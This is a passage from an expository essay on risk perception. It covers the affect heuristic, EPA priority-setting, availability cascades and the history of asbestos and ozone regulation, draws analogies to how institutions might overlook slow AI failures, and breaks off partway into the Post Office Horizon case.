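Alhakami and Slovic reported in 1994 that the riskier people think something is, the less beneficial they tend to think it is. Yet one might expect actual risk and benefit to rise together among the activities that survive, because those that are both dangerous and useless tend to die out.

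Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, suggested that people judge both the risks and the benefits of something from a single feeling about it. If so, the negative relationship between the two judgments should be stronger when people have no time to think. Students rated the risks and benefits of various technologies and activities, some of them against a deadline, and the relationship was stronger under time pressure.

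Their second experiment tested cause and effect more directly. Students read a short text about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives that described either the risk or the benefit as high or low. A text describing high benefits tended to lower students' judgments of risk, although it didn't mention risk. A text describing high risk tended to lower their judgments of benefit.

Efendić and colleagues, in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment in two larger studies and again found a strong negative relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit. Contrary to one of the four predictions, reading about low benefits did not raise perceived risk. They also found evidence that the relationship can depend on people's mood.

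This effect has the best support of any in this section, but feeling isn't the only possible explanation for it. People who read that a technology is very useful may infer that its makers had good reason to make it safe. Under either explanation, staff at an AI developer hear a lot about their product's benefits and may come to see it as safer than the evidence warrants. That would lower their estimates of the risk from both vivid and dull failures, so it can't by itself explain why an institution would notice one kind and not the other.

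### Small chances and single victims

Strong feelings may also make people less sensitive to probability. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people how much they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or receiving a short, painful but harmless electric shock. These were the median answers:

| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
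| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The chance of harm is 99 times higher in the second column, but people would pay only 18 times as much to avoid losing the money and less than one and a half times as much to avoid the shock. If regulators thought this way about a frightening AI accident, good evidence that it was very unlikely would hardly reassure them.

In another of their experiments, 70% of participants preferred $50 to a kiss from their favorite movie star when both were certain, but 65% preferred the kiss when each had a 1% chance. This reversal did not appear when many laboratories repeated the experiment for *Many Labs 2* (2018). In *Valuing Money and Things* (2010), McGraw, Shafir and Todorov propose an explanation for the shock result that doesn't involve emotion. People can easily multiply $20 by 1% but have no obvious way to multiply a shock by 1%, so they think mainly about the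 shock itself. The same difficulty would arise with a dull harm that has no price, such as a model's reasoning becoming harder to read.

The identified-victim effect is the tendency to help one particular person more readily than a larger number of unnamed people. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and Callousness*, paid participants $5 to fill in a survey, then invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Participants who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.83 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.17.

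The researchers also explained the effect to some participants before asking for a donation. The explanation cut donations to Rokia by about half, to $1.36, but barely changed donations in response to the statistics, which were $1.26. Training safety staff to distrust vivid incidents could similarly make them less concerned about those incidents without making them more concerned about slow trends.

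But the effect is in doubt. In a meta-analysis, Lee and Feeley (2016) found an average correlation of only 0.05 between describing a single victim and people's willingness to help. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people and found no difference in donations between those shown Rokia and those shown the statistics. Donations also don't directly measure judgments of risk, since a person can give more to Rokia without believing that her problem is more common.

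### What surveys about AI can show

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, by Philipp Brauner and colleagues, provides the most detailed data on how such feelings apply to AI. In the study, 1,100 people in Germany each rated 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as making medical diagnoses or deciding about people's deaths. They rated how likely, risky and useful each one was, and how positive or negative it was overall.

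Across the 71 scenarios, the overall rating correlated at 0.90 with benefit, −0.80 with risk and only 0.05 with likelihood. Risk and benefit together explained 96.5% of the variation in the overall rating. They correlated negatively with each other (−0.52), as the affect heuristic predicts.

People seem to have ignored likelihood when they rated the overall value of possible AI developments, but that was the correct way to answer the question and doesn't show that they judged by feeling. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a companion study, gives the question's wording, which asked people to judge each development "should it come true". Similarly, someone asked whether a house fire would be bad if it happened has no reason to consider how likely a fire is.

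Even a question that did call for likelihood could produce a correlation near zero. Suppose a perfectly logical person multiplies the value of each scenario by its chance:

| | Chance | Value if it happens | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and unlikely | 20% | +10 | +2 |
| Good and likely | 80% | +10 | +8 |
| Bad and unlikely | 20% | −10 | −2 |
| Bad and likely | 80% | −10 | −8 |

The correlation between the first column and the last is exactly zero, even though chance affects every answer. A higher chance makes good scenarios better and bad ones worse, so these effects cancel out. To test whether people neglect probability, a researcher would have to change the stated chance of one scenario and see whether its ratings changed.

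The correlations with risk and benefit can't show whether people dislike a scenario because it seems risky or call it risky because they dislike it. "Useful" and "positive" are also close in meaning, so part of the correlation between them may come from asking nearly the same question twice. The 96.5% figure comes from averages, so Sjöberg's objection applies to it.

The companion study compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. The experts thought the scenarios were more likely, less risky and more useful. The study estimated that the public gave risk half as much weight as benefit, while the experts gave it a third as much. The public's ratio depends on the analysis, since the coefficients in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* put it at about 0.7. The experts may know which dangers are manageable, so their lower weight on risk doesn't show that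 they are mistaken. The results do suggest that experts, like the public, judge AI's risks and benefits together.

### When a feeling is evidence

The neurologist Antonio Damasio argues that people need feelings to make good decisions, which is a reason for institutions not to ignore them. In a 1997 experiment by Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, people drew cards from four decks, two of which offered large wins but even larger losses. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for those two decks, and started avoiding them before they could explain why. Patients with damage to a part of the frontal lobe that links emotion to decisions did not sweat beforehand and kept choosing the bad decks.

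Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) asked players more detailed questions and found that most already knew which decks were better by the time they chose well. The feeling may have accompanied the knowledge instead of preceding it. But people often don't mention what they know until someone asks the right question, and a feeling can be the first sign of that knowledge. Some testers of OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, felt that an update was slightly off even though its test scores were good.

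The philosopher Sabine Roeser argues that sympathy and indignation help people notice moral concerns such as consent. Slovic, who did much to develop the affect heuristic, also defends the place of such concerns in laypeople's judgments of risk. Roeser thinks that both emotions and calculations can be wrong, and that people can examine both. Slovic thinks analysis needs feeling too, because people may not act on a large number of deaths unless they can feel what it means.

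Whether a feeling is useful depends on what caused it. Unease from watching a model behave strangely may contain information about the model, unlike unease from a bad night's sleep or a frightening film. An AI company could test whether its reviewers' hunches are informative by asking them to record the hunches before they see any test scores, then checking a year later how many were right. If hunches and scores together distinguish real dangers from false ones better than scores alone, the company should use both in its reviews. Hunches would help least with slow trends, because reviewers who see only a yearly average have no strange behavior to react to.

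### Experts and officials

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public. The violence-risk studies suggest that vivid descriptions can affect clinicians too, and there is some evidence from other professions.

Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and estimated how often each was to blame. Those who saw the full diagram put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw a diagram without the branches for starting problems, ignition problems and mischief, so their figure for "other" should have risen to 46.8%, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches. Some of them may have trusted that whoever drew the diagram had included the main causes. Staff who fill in an AI incident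 form might make the same assumption, and a slow failure without its own box would then fall under "other", which people tend to underestimate.

Toxicologists are a harder test of whether feelings shape judgments of risk, because judging small risks is their job. Slovic and colleagues asked members of the British Toxicological Society how they felt about 30 chemicals and other items, and how risky a very small exposure to each would be, defined as less than a hundredth of the level at which a regulator would begin to worry. At such doses, all the risks should have been close to zero. Yet 95 of the 97 toxicologists tended to rate substances they disliked as riskier, with a median correlation of −0.50 between liking and risk. Each correlation was calculated from one person's ratings, so averaging across people can't have produced the pattern. Some may have believed that certain substances have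 no safe dose, in which case knowledge could explain both the dislike and the rating.

Evidence about officials is thinner and less direct. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave standard decision problems to politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were at least as prone as ordinary citizens to several known errors, such as choosing differently depending on whether the same outcomes were described as lives saved or lives lost. Holding office is therefore unlikely to protect people from such errors, but the study didn't test availability or affect. The politicians also answered alone, whereas in a legislature, committees, staff and opponents might correct one member's mistake or share it.

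## How a public agency chose its priorities

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is a good test case for whether an institution shares the biases of individuals. In 1987 its staff ranked environmental problems by risk, which made it possible to compare the ranking with where the agency directed its effort and with public opinion.

### The 1987 ranking

About 75 managers and experts spent nine months on the EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987). Richard Morgenstern, the head of the agency's policy analysis office, explained the method in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (1987). The staff divided the field into 31 problems, such as pesticide residues on food and abandoned hazardous waste sites. Four groups then ranked the problems, each by a different kind of risk: cancer, other harm to health, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as poor visibility.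 The staff didn't combine the rankings because they had no common unit for measuring harms as different as birth defects and dead rivers.

The groups considered only the risk that remained under existing controls. They ignored the cost of reducing it, the agency's legal authority, and whether people had chosen the risk or shared it fairly, which matters a great deal to the public in the psychometric surveys. The ranking was therefore a measure of seriousness that didn't depend on public attention. These are some of the results, alongside national polls that used slightly different categories:

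| | Risk according to EPA staff | EPA's effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor air pollution, including radon | High for health | Low | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | Low | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare | Low | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Low | Medium |
| Accidental releases of toxic chemicals | Relatively high | Low | High |
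| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |

Morgenstern concluded that the agency's priorities fit public opinion better than they fit the estimated risks. Leslie Roberts (1990) reported in the *Science* article *Counting on Science at EPA* that the agency was spending several billion dollars on waste cleanup and several million on indoor air pollution and climate change. Spending would have been proportional to risk only if waste sites caused roughly a thousand times as much expected harm as those two problems, but the staff ranked waste sites below both.

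The agency's priorities did not always match public opinion. It put little effort into chemical accidents, which were vivid and widely feared, especially after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. It put a lot of effort into underground storage tanks and ordinary municipal waste, although neither is an obvious source of dread.

The law explains much of this. EPA administered nine major statutes, and Congress held it responsible for every missed goal, even when staff had been working on something more serious. Another agency had the main responsibility for consumer products, and EPA had no clear authority over indoor air. Congress had also created Superfund, a fund for cleaning up abandoned waste sites, and paid for it largely with taxes on the oil and chemical industries. EPA officials couldn't simply spend that money on radon. Officials unmoved by emotion would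 have had to adopt a fairly similar budget. If emotion distorted the agency's priorities, it probably did so mainly through voters and members of Congress.

The ranking was partly guesswork. The staff had reasonably good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, but hundreds or thousands of other chemicals might have belonged in the same group. They had to guess whether those 30 were the worst or just the best studied.

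A problem could also rank low partly because the agency's efforts were working. EPA had worked hard to control industrial water pollution, and the risk might have returned if the agency had stopped. Morgenstern thought this didn't apply to hazardous waste, where the risk looked low even without much past effort. He also suspected that the first dollars spent on a neglected problem usually do more good than additional dollars spent on a familiar one. This is plausible, but the study didn't examine what any action would cost or achieve.

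### What the science advisers concluded

William Reilly, who became head of EPA in 1989, asked the agency's Science Advisory Board to check the ranking. In *Reducing Risk* (1990), the board's 39 reviewers, mostly outside scientists and engineers, agreed that spending had little relation to risk. They called EPA a "reactive" agency that waited for the public to complain and Congress to pass a law.

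The ecology panel put climate change and the loss of the ozone layer among the highest risks. It rated oil spills low, although the tanker *Exxon Valdez* had spilled about 11 million gallons off Alaska 18 months earlier. The health panel thought the data were too poor for a full ranking, but it named four high risks, including indoor pollution and workers' exposure to chemicals.

The board also added habitat destruction and species extinction, which the 1987 list had left out. The staff had drawn up that list's 31 categories to match the agency's existing programs. William Cooper, the ecologist who led the ecology panel, said this "makes no damn scientific sense". The staff ranked only the categories in front of them, much like the mechanics who hardly noticed that branches were missing from a diagram of car faults. The board suspected that people took ecological damage less seriously because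 it is often subtle, slow and cumulative. This is close to the claim that slow AI failures get less attention, but the board didn't test its explanation.

Reilly could redirect little of his agency's budget. One of his officials, Dan Beardsley, estimated that laws, salaries, rent and other fixed costs took up 80% of it. Congress had made clear how it wanted another 15% spent, so only 5% was flexible. Even so, funding for radon and climate change was rising by 1990, while funding for hazardous waste stayed fairly steady, according to the *Science* article. GAO's *Environmental Protection* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, adds that EPA had started to analyze how much each proposed budget change would raise or lower risk.

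By 2000 these comparisons had become routine, but EPA officials told Congress that year that the agency would probably never set its budget by ranking risks alone. They gave examples of rankings within programs, such as one that helped decide which of 174 categories of industrial air pollution to regulate first. Ranking risks within a program is a much smaller change than moving billions of dollars from waste to radon.

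### How public feeling reaches an agency

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Roger Kasperson and colleagues, 1988) describes how a danger can have effects far beyond its direct harm. Scientists, reporters, activists and officials each select and interpret information about an event as they pass it on. People then respond with boycotts, lawsuits or demands for regulation, which affect companies and places that had nothing to do with the event. The same process can also weaken a signal. Radon, for example, has no polluter to blame, and people dying of lung cancer rarely know whether radon caused it.

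This framework is better for explaining events afterward than for predicting them, because any amount of attention a danger gets can be explained by saying that someone amplified or weakened it.

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe a more specific mechanism, the availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it, so more of them repeat it. Some people repeat it because they know little about the subject and assume others know more. Others have doubts but keep quiet for fear of seeming callous. Activists can start a cascade deliberately by publicizing a striking case.

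One of Kuran and Sunstein's cases is Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, where a company had buried about 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In the late 1970s chemicals seeped into basements, and a resident, Lois Gibbs, organized her neighbors to demand relocation. In 1980 a small study for the EPA reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. Within days President Carter declared an emergency that allowed hundreds more families to leave, and Congress created Superfund that December. The study had no proper control group, and later reviewers sharply criticized it. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the alarm went far beyond the evidence and committed the country to years of expensive cleanups.

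The case fits the 1987 ranking well, since hazardous waste was the clearest example of high effort spent on a modest estimated risk. But the residents had reason to worry, because there were chemicals in their basements. New York's health department later found no overall excess of cancer among them, though it found more birth defects than expected. Moving the families may have been a sensible precaution even if the national program that followed was too large.

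Institutions can also influence the public. CU Boulder (2020) describes experiments in which briefly directing people's attention to an environmental risk made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing. A large federal cleanup program directs attention to waste every time it announces a new site. EPA's own work may therefore have produced some of the agreement between its priorities and the polls.

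In *The Politics of Attention*, a study of how governments respond to problems of all kinds, Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner (2005) found that most yearly changes in US federal spending are tiny and a few are huge, with fewer moderate changes than a bell curve would have. They argue that because attention is limited and many people can block a decision, governments ignore a problem for years, then suddenly change course, often too far. Many people could block decisions on environmental policy. Reilly (1990), in *Aiming Before We Shoot*, complained that more than 80 congressional committees and subcommittees were involved in it.

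In a simple model, a problem gets worse by one unit a year, and the government acts only when policy seems to be ten units behind. It does nothing for nine years and makes a ten-unit change in the tenth. If an accident in the sixth year makes the problem look four units worse than it is, the government makes the ten-unit change that year, although six units would have been enough.

In this example the accident causes an overreaction of four units, but it also ends the neglect four years early. Most of the response goes to a problem that already existed, though nearly all of it would seem excessive to someone who compared it only with the damage from the accident. The model also produces long delays without any accident or emotion, so a slow response to a slowly developing problem doesn't by itself show that a lack of vividness caused the delay.

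### Should an agency follow public concern?

All of this assumes that EPA should have followed its experts. At a 1990 GAO meeting, the counsel for the House Committee on Energy and Commerce disagreed, saying that Congress must respond to public perceptions and that risk assessments aren't enough to set policy. EPA officials took a similar position in 2000, saying that the agency is obliged to respond when a community thinks a problem is pressing, even if the problem ranks low.

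A government has good reason to spend more on a waste site than on an equal risk from radon. A company imposed the waste on its neighbors, who can't clean it up themselves, while a homeowner can usually test for radon and pay to reduce it. EPA's staff deliberately left such differences out of the 1987 ranking. A democracy is entitled to consider them, and the staff had no special authority to decide how much they matter.

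This argument doesn't justify the neglect of global warming, which no household can fix and which people impose on others, including children too young to vote. It also doesn't excuse mistaken beliefs about the facts, such as those about nuclear power. And people can't ask for protection from a danger they have never heard of.

GAO recommended a reasonable compromise: EPA would teach the public about relative risks and work with Congress to move money toward the larger risks, but elected officials would still decide. By the same standard, a government that spends little on slow AI failures isn't necessarily making a mistake if voters understand the evidence and care more about something else. Low public concern is a much weaker reason to spend little if few voters have heard of the problem.

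### Whether one danger crowds out another

According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have a limited capacity to worry, so a vivid danger will take some attention away from a dull one. Grist (2010) describes early evidence from Argentine farmers, who rated their worries about politics, the economy and the weather before and after seeing a climate forecast. The forecast made them worry more about the climate and less about politics, although the political situation hadn't changed.

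Grist also reports that when unemployment rose in a California county, fewer residents named the environment as the most important policy issue. This is weaker evidence, because residents could name only one issue, and some may have switched to unemployment while worrying about the environment as much as before.

The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a better test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020. They used four measures of how serious people thought climate change was. Three didn't change significantly, and the fourth fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. Even during a lockdown, 55% considered climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, compared with 33% for COVID-19. Protests and wildfires between the two surveys may have raised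 concern about climate change and hidden some of the drop caused by the pandemic.

But people talked about climate change much less. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, also found that attention to climate change fell during the pandemic but worry about it did not, in cities in the United States, Italy and China. They suggest that attention may be the limited resource. Other studies have found that climate worry falls during pandemics and wars, and *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, calls the evidence mixed.

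If attention is what runs out, officials might sincerely say that a slow danger worries them as much as ever and still not discuss it for a year.

### The experiments on existential risk

Critics often complain that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran the first experiment with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans.

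Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that writing style would not differ between the groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

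The existential headlines did raise concern about existential risk. On a five-point scale, they increased AI's perceived capability of causing such outcomes by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These were their effects on ratings of *immediate* harms:

| | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, experiment 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, experiment 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
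| Capability, experiment 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, experiment 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, experiment 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, experiment 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, experiment 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The values in the last column are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses tested, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as significant. Crowding out would produce negative effects, but six of the seven are positive. The only significant effect is positive, which fits a rival theory called affect generalization. As *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern* explains, this theory predicts that worry about one threat will spread to related ones.

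The drop in perceived impact in the second experiment is the best evidence for distraction, but it just missed significance and didn't recur in the third, larger experiment. The effect there was +0.11 (unadjusted *p* = 0.45), which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A small drop is still possible, but one as large as 0.42 is unlikely.

These results are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about present harms, at least in the short term. Participants in the third experiment also still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. But a few headlines can't reproduce the effect of months of news coverage, and Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

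These participants could raise one rating without lowering another, but institutions have limited time, and a legislator who spends a day on one hearing can't spend it on a different one. Like the psychometric surveys, the questionnaire couldn't show which harms people would overlook without a prompt. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people treat AI systems as human, likewise accepts the finding for individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

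Beardsley's estimate shows how severely an urgent incident could crowd out other spending. If only 5% of an agency's budget is flexible and an incident requires 3% of the total budget, the incident uses 60% of the flexible money. The remaining 40% has to cover everything else that depends on flexible money, including slow problems without their own law.

Public alarm can also bring in new money, as it did when Love Canal led to Superfund. But EPA's operating budget, which excluded Superfund, was $1.7 billion in both 1979 and 1991 after adjusting for inflation, even though Congress had given the agency new duties on asbestos, drinking water, radon and leaking tanks in between.

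## Three slow harms: asbestos, the ozone layer and the Post Office's accounting software

The EPA's ranking compared many problems at one moment, but following a single problem over decades shows what officials knew each time they failed to act, and what finally changed. Asbestos disease, the thinning of the ozone layer and the false accounts at the British Post Office all built up without a single disaster. In two of these cases, a television program retold facts officials already had.

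### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire. Breathing its dust can scar the lungs, a disease called asbestosis, and can cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, trace the British response over a century:

| | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1898 | Factory inspector Lucy Deane reports lung injuries among asbestos workers | None |
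| 1906 | A doctor tells a government inquiry about a patient who said nine of his workmates had died | The inquiry leaves asbestos off its list of industrial diseases |
| 1930 | A government study finds asbestosis in 66% of workers with 20 or more years' service | Dust limits and compensation in 1931, but only two prosecutions by 1968 |
| 1955 | Richard Doll finds ten times the expected risk of lung cancer in long-serving workers | Compensation for lung cancer about 30 years later, and only for people who also have asbestosis |
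| 1960–64 | Researchers link mesothelioma to asbestos, sometimes after only months of exposure | New rules in 1969 that still ignore cancer |
| 1979 | A government committee recommends tighter controls | Action after a 1982 documentary |
| 1998–99 | | Britain and the European Union ban all asbestos |

The historian Peter Bartrip argues in *Too little too late* that the story of an ignored warning depends on hindsight. He finds isolated references to the danger before the late 1920s, but no compelling medical evidence or sustained call for regulation. He has a point about the early years. Montague Murray, the doctor in 1906, had only his patient's word for the nine deaths, and he told the inquiry that factories were now taking more care over dust. Historians still disagree about how many deaths a French factory inspector reported that year. Gee and Greenberg give about 50, while Times Higher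 Education's *Hazards of unsettling the dust* (2001) gives 16 in the factory's first five years.

But the evidence was weak partly because nobody collected it. Deane had explained in 1898 that convincing proof would require statistics comparing workers' mortality, and no official gathered them. Hindsight also can't explain why the government hardly enforced its rules in the decades after 1930, when it had its own study.

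Gee and Greenberg's chapter appeared in *Late lessons from early warnings*, two volumes of case studies that the European Environment Agency published in 2001 and 2013. The editors attribute such delays mainly to businesses and institutions. The agency's *Twelve late lessons* describes asbestos as a clear case of "persistent obstruction and misinformation by vested interests". *In conclusion*, from the second volume, lists barriers to timely action, including short political and financial horizons, powerful vested interests, cautious science and institutions that favor the status quo. It does not list a lack of emotional response.

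There is good evidence of obstruction by the asbestos industry. Directors of Turner Brothers, a large British asbestos company, tried to suppress Doll's findings. In the United States, a doctor named Irving Selikoff found asbestos disease in 15 of 17 patients from one manufacturer's plant. The manufacturer refused to show him its records, so he used trade union records instead. Industry cartels slowed the spread of substitutes, although some American oil refineries had used mineral wool as insulation since the 1940s. Turner Brothers' yearly profits peaked at almost £9 million in 1965, while workers, their families and the health service bore most of the cost of the disease.

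The behavior of insurers also suggests that money mattered. American and Canadian insurers refused to cover asbestos workers in 1918, a year after Britain's Factory Department had decided that the evidence didn't justify further action. Vividness doesn't easily explain the difference, because neither had a disaster or a famous victim to react to. But the insurers, unlike the department, would have had to pay for the deaths. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two may also have wanted different amounts of proof.

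The long delay before illness gave companies an argument almost impossible to disprove. Mesothelioma appears about 40 years after first exposure. Suppose a factory halves its dust every ten years. A worker who falls ill today first breathed air 16 times as dusty as today's, so the company can argue that his illness is no evidence about present conditions. In 40 years it can argue the same about workers exposed today. Murray's remark in 1906 was an early version of this argument, and company doctors and officials repeated it for decades. AI developers could use it much sooner, because a new model may replace a misbehaving one within months.

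Inside the factories, vividness made the danger look smaller. When Gee visited asbestos plants in the 1980s as a trade union adviser, workers pointed to the healthy pensioners who came to the company's annual party, but the workers who had died young were absent. People who judge a risk by the examples they can remember will underestimate it when the victims are out of sight.

The Agency's explanation also has a weakness. Its editors asked contributors to the first volume when the first credible warning came, what regulators did about it, what the costs and benefits were, and what lessons followed. A contributor could answer these questions without considering whether the warning was dull, so the absence of emotion from the list isn't evidence that it played no part. The contributors were also close to their subjects. Greenberg had been a government medical inspector of factories and had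 helped set up Britain's first register of mesothelioma cases.

One episode suggests that emotion played a part. In 1979 a government committee recommended licensing the contractors who removed asbestos and lowering the permitted level of dust. In 1982 Yorkshire Television broadcast *Alice, a Fight for Life*, a two-hour documentary about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old with mesothelioma who had worked at an asbestos plant for only a few months. Doll, whose statistics had established the risk of lung cancer, was among those who criticized the program as unscientific and emotional. The government responded by carrying out the committee's recommendations. In 1984 it set the limit for white asbestos at half the committee's figure, and the limit for brown asbestos at two fifths of the committee's target.

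The basic medical facts had been known for nearly 20 years by then, so the documentary probably sped up the response. Campaigns by trade unions, members of Parliament and victims' families added pressure too. Television programs in 1971 and 1975 had also prompted official investigations, but neither they nor the documentary led quickly to a ban. According to a Dutch estimate that Gee and Greenberg cite, banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims, compared with the 52,600 expected between 1969 and 2030.

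### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone and comes out of the reaction unchanged, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer, but nobody could see any of this happening.

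Congress nevertheless held hearings in 1974, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in nonessential spray cans. It acted within four years on a disputed theory, without an accident or an identifiable victim. This counts against the strong claim that institutions ignore any danger until an event draws attention to it. But the harm was cancer, which people dread, and spray cans were easy to give up. IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) connects the 1974 warning with a call for a boycott, so consumers could also act before the government did.

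Press interest then faded. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* reports that the *New York Times* ran about 20 stories on ozone in 1982, more than ten leading newspapers together ran in any other year between 1977 and 1985. Forecasts had also become less alarming. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected CFCs to destroy about 16% of the ozone layer eventually, but by 1982 it expected a loss of between 5% and 9%. The decline in press interest was therefore partly a reasonable response to the evidence.

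In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third in the southern spring. *Twelve late lessons* calls this discovery essentially a matter of luck, because it came from general research that was not looking for it. An American satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

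Polls don't fit well with the usual account, in which the image of a hole in the sky produced this agreement. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* says the discovery frightened the world and leaders then coordinated their response. But in a survey of Americans in December 1987 and January 1988, ozone depletion ranked 14th among 28 environmental problems, behind farm runoff and contaminated tap water, and fewer than half of respondents expressed "serious concern". Dialogue Earth concludes that governments acted without much public pressure. However, a treaty needs only enough pressure to outweigh its opponents, and even a minority of Americans is tens of millions of people.

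The hole's role in the negotiations is also uncertain. Governments had signed a general agreement to protect the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before Farman's paper. When they signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole, and research planes were still collecting the decisive measurements over Antarctica. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the hole had not influenced the talks. He may have underestimated its effect, since the diplomats had probably read about it in newspapers, but it was not part of the formal case for the treaty.

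The ozone hole was strong evidence as well as a memorable image. No forecast had included such a large and rapid loss, so it gave people good reason to doubt the reassuring models, much as the accident at Three Mile Island gave them reason to doubt estimates of reactor safety. Even someone who had seen only Farman's figures should have become more worried. Because the evidence and the image arrived together, nobody can say how much each contributed to people's concern.

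Several accounts give more weight to industry. DuPont, an American chemical company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It identified a possible substitute in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. It cut back this research when new regulation looked unlikely and returned to it in 1986, the year it came out in favor of international limits. By 1988 the head of its CFC division was describing the market for substitutes as an opportunity. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, notes that people often cite the treaty as one of the clearest examples of business influence on environmental negotiations. He writes that leading chemical companies, such as DuPont and its British competitor ICI, played an important part in shaping governments' positions. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) also emphasize DuPont's economic interests, along with the political effect of the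 ozone hole and the threat of American regulation.

That combination seems most plausible. DuPont knew of a substitute in 1980 but kept making CFCs, so something else must have changed by 1986. Asbestos had substitutes too, but companies went on selling it for decades. One difference is that DuPont could make and sell the replacement for CFCs, whereas a company that owned asbestos mines had little to gain from mineral wool.

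The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously, but in 1997 it voted 95–0 against joining a climate treaty on the terms that the Kyoto Protocol then adopted. Ozone depletion and climate change were both slow, global and invisible. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2008) argues that the American position differed because Americans expected to gain far more than they paid from protecting the ozone layer and expected the opposite from Kyoto. EPA had estimated that CFC controls would bring the United States benefits worth trillions of dollars and cost it tens of billions.

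*Ozone Histories of Convenience* (Grundmann, 2012) disputes this use of the ozone story as a lesson in cost-benefit analysis, and Daniel Magraw, in a response to Sunstein's article, thinks the article downplays the differences between the two problems. One difference is that most of the benefits in EPA's calculation came from preventing skin cancer, so an official moved by fear of cancer and one persuaded by the figures would both have supported the treaty. The calculation has since looked sound. CHE (2013), an environmental health group, cites a United Nations estimate that action on CFCs from 1987 prevents 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataracts.

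### The Post Office's Horizon software

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in thousands of branches. Subpostmasters, self-employed people who run local branches, used it to record sales and cash. If Horizon showed more money than the branch had in its safe, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster responsible for the shortfall.

A fault that came to light in 2015 shows how the software could create a false debt. A subpostmaster in Scotland recorded a transfer of £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch. The screen froze, so she pressed the key several more times, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, for a total of £32,000. This left an apparent shortfall of £24,000, although no money was missing.

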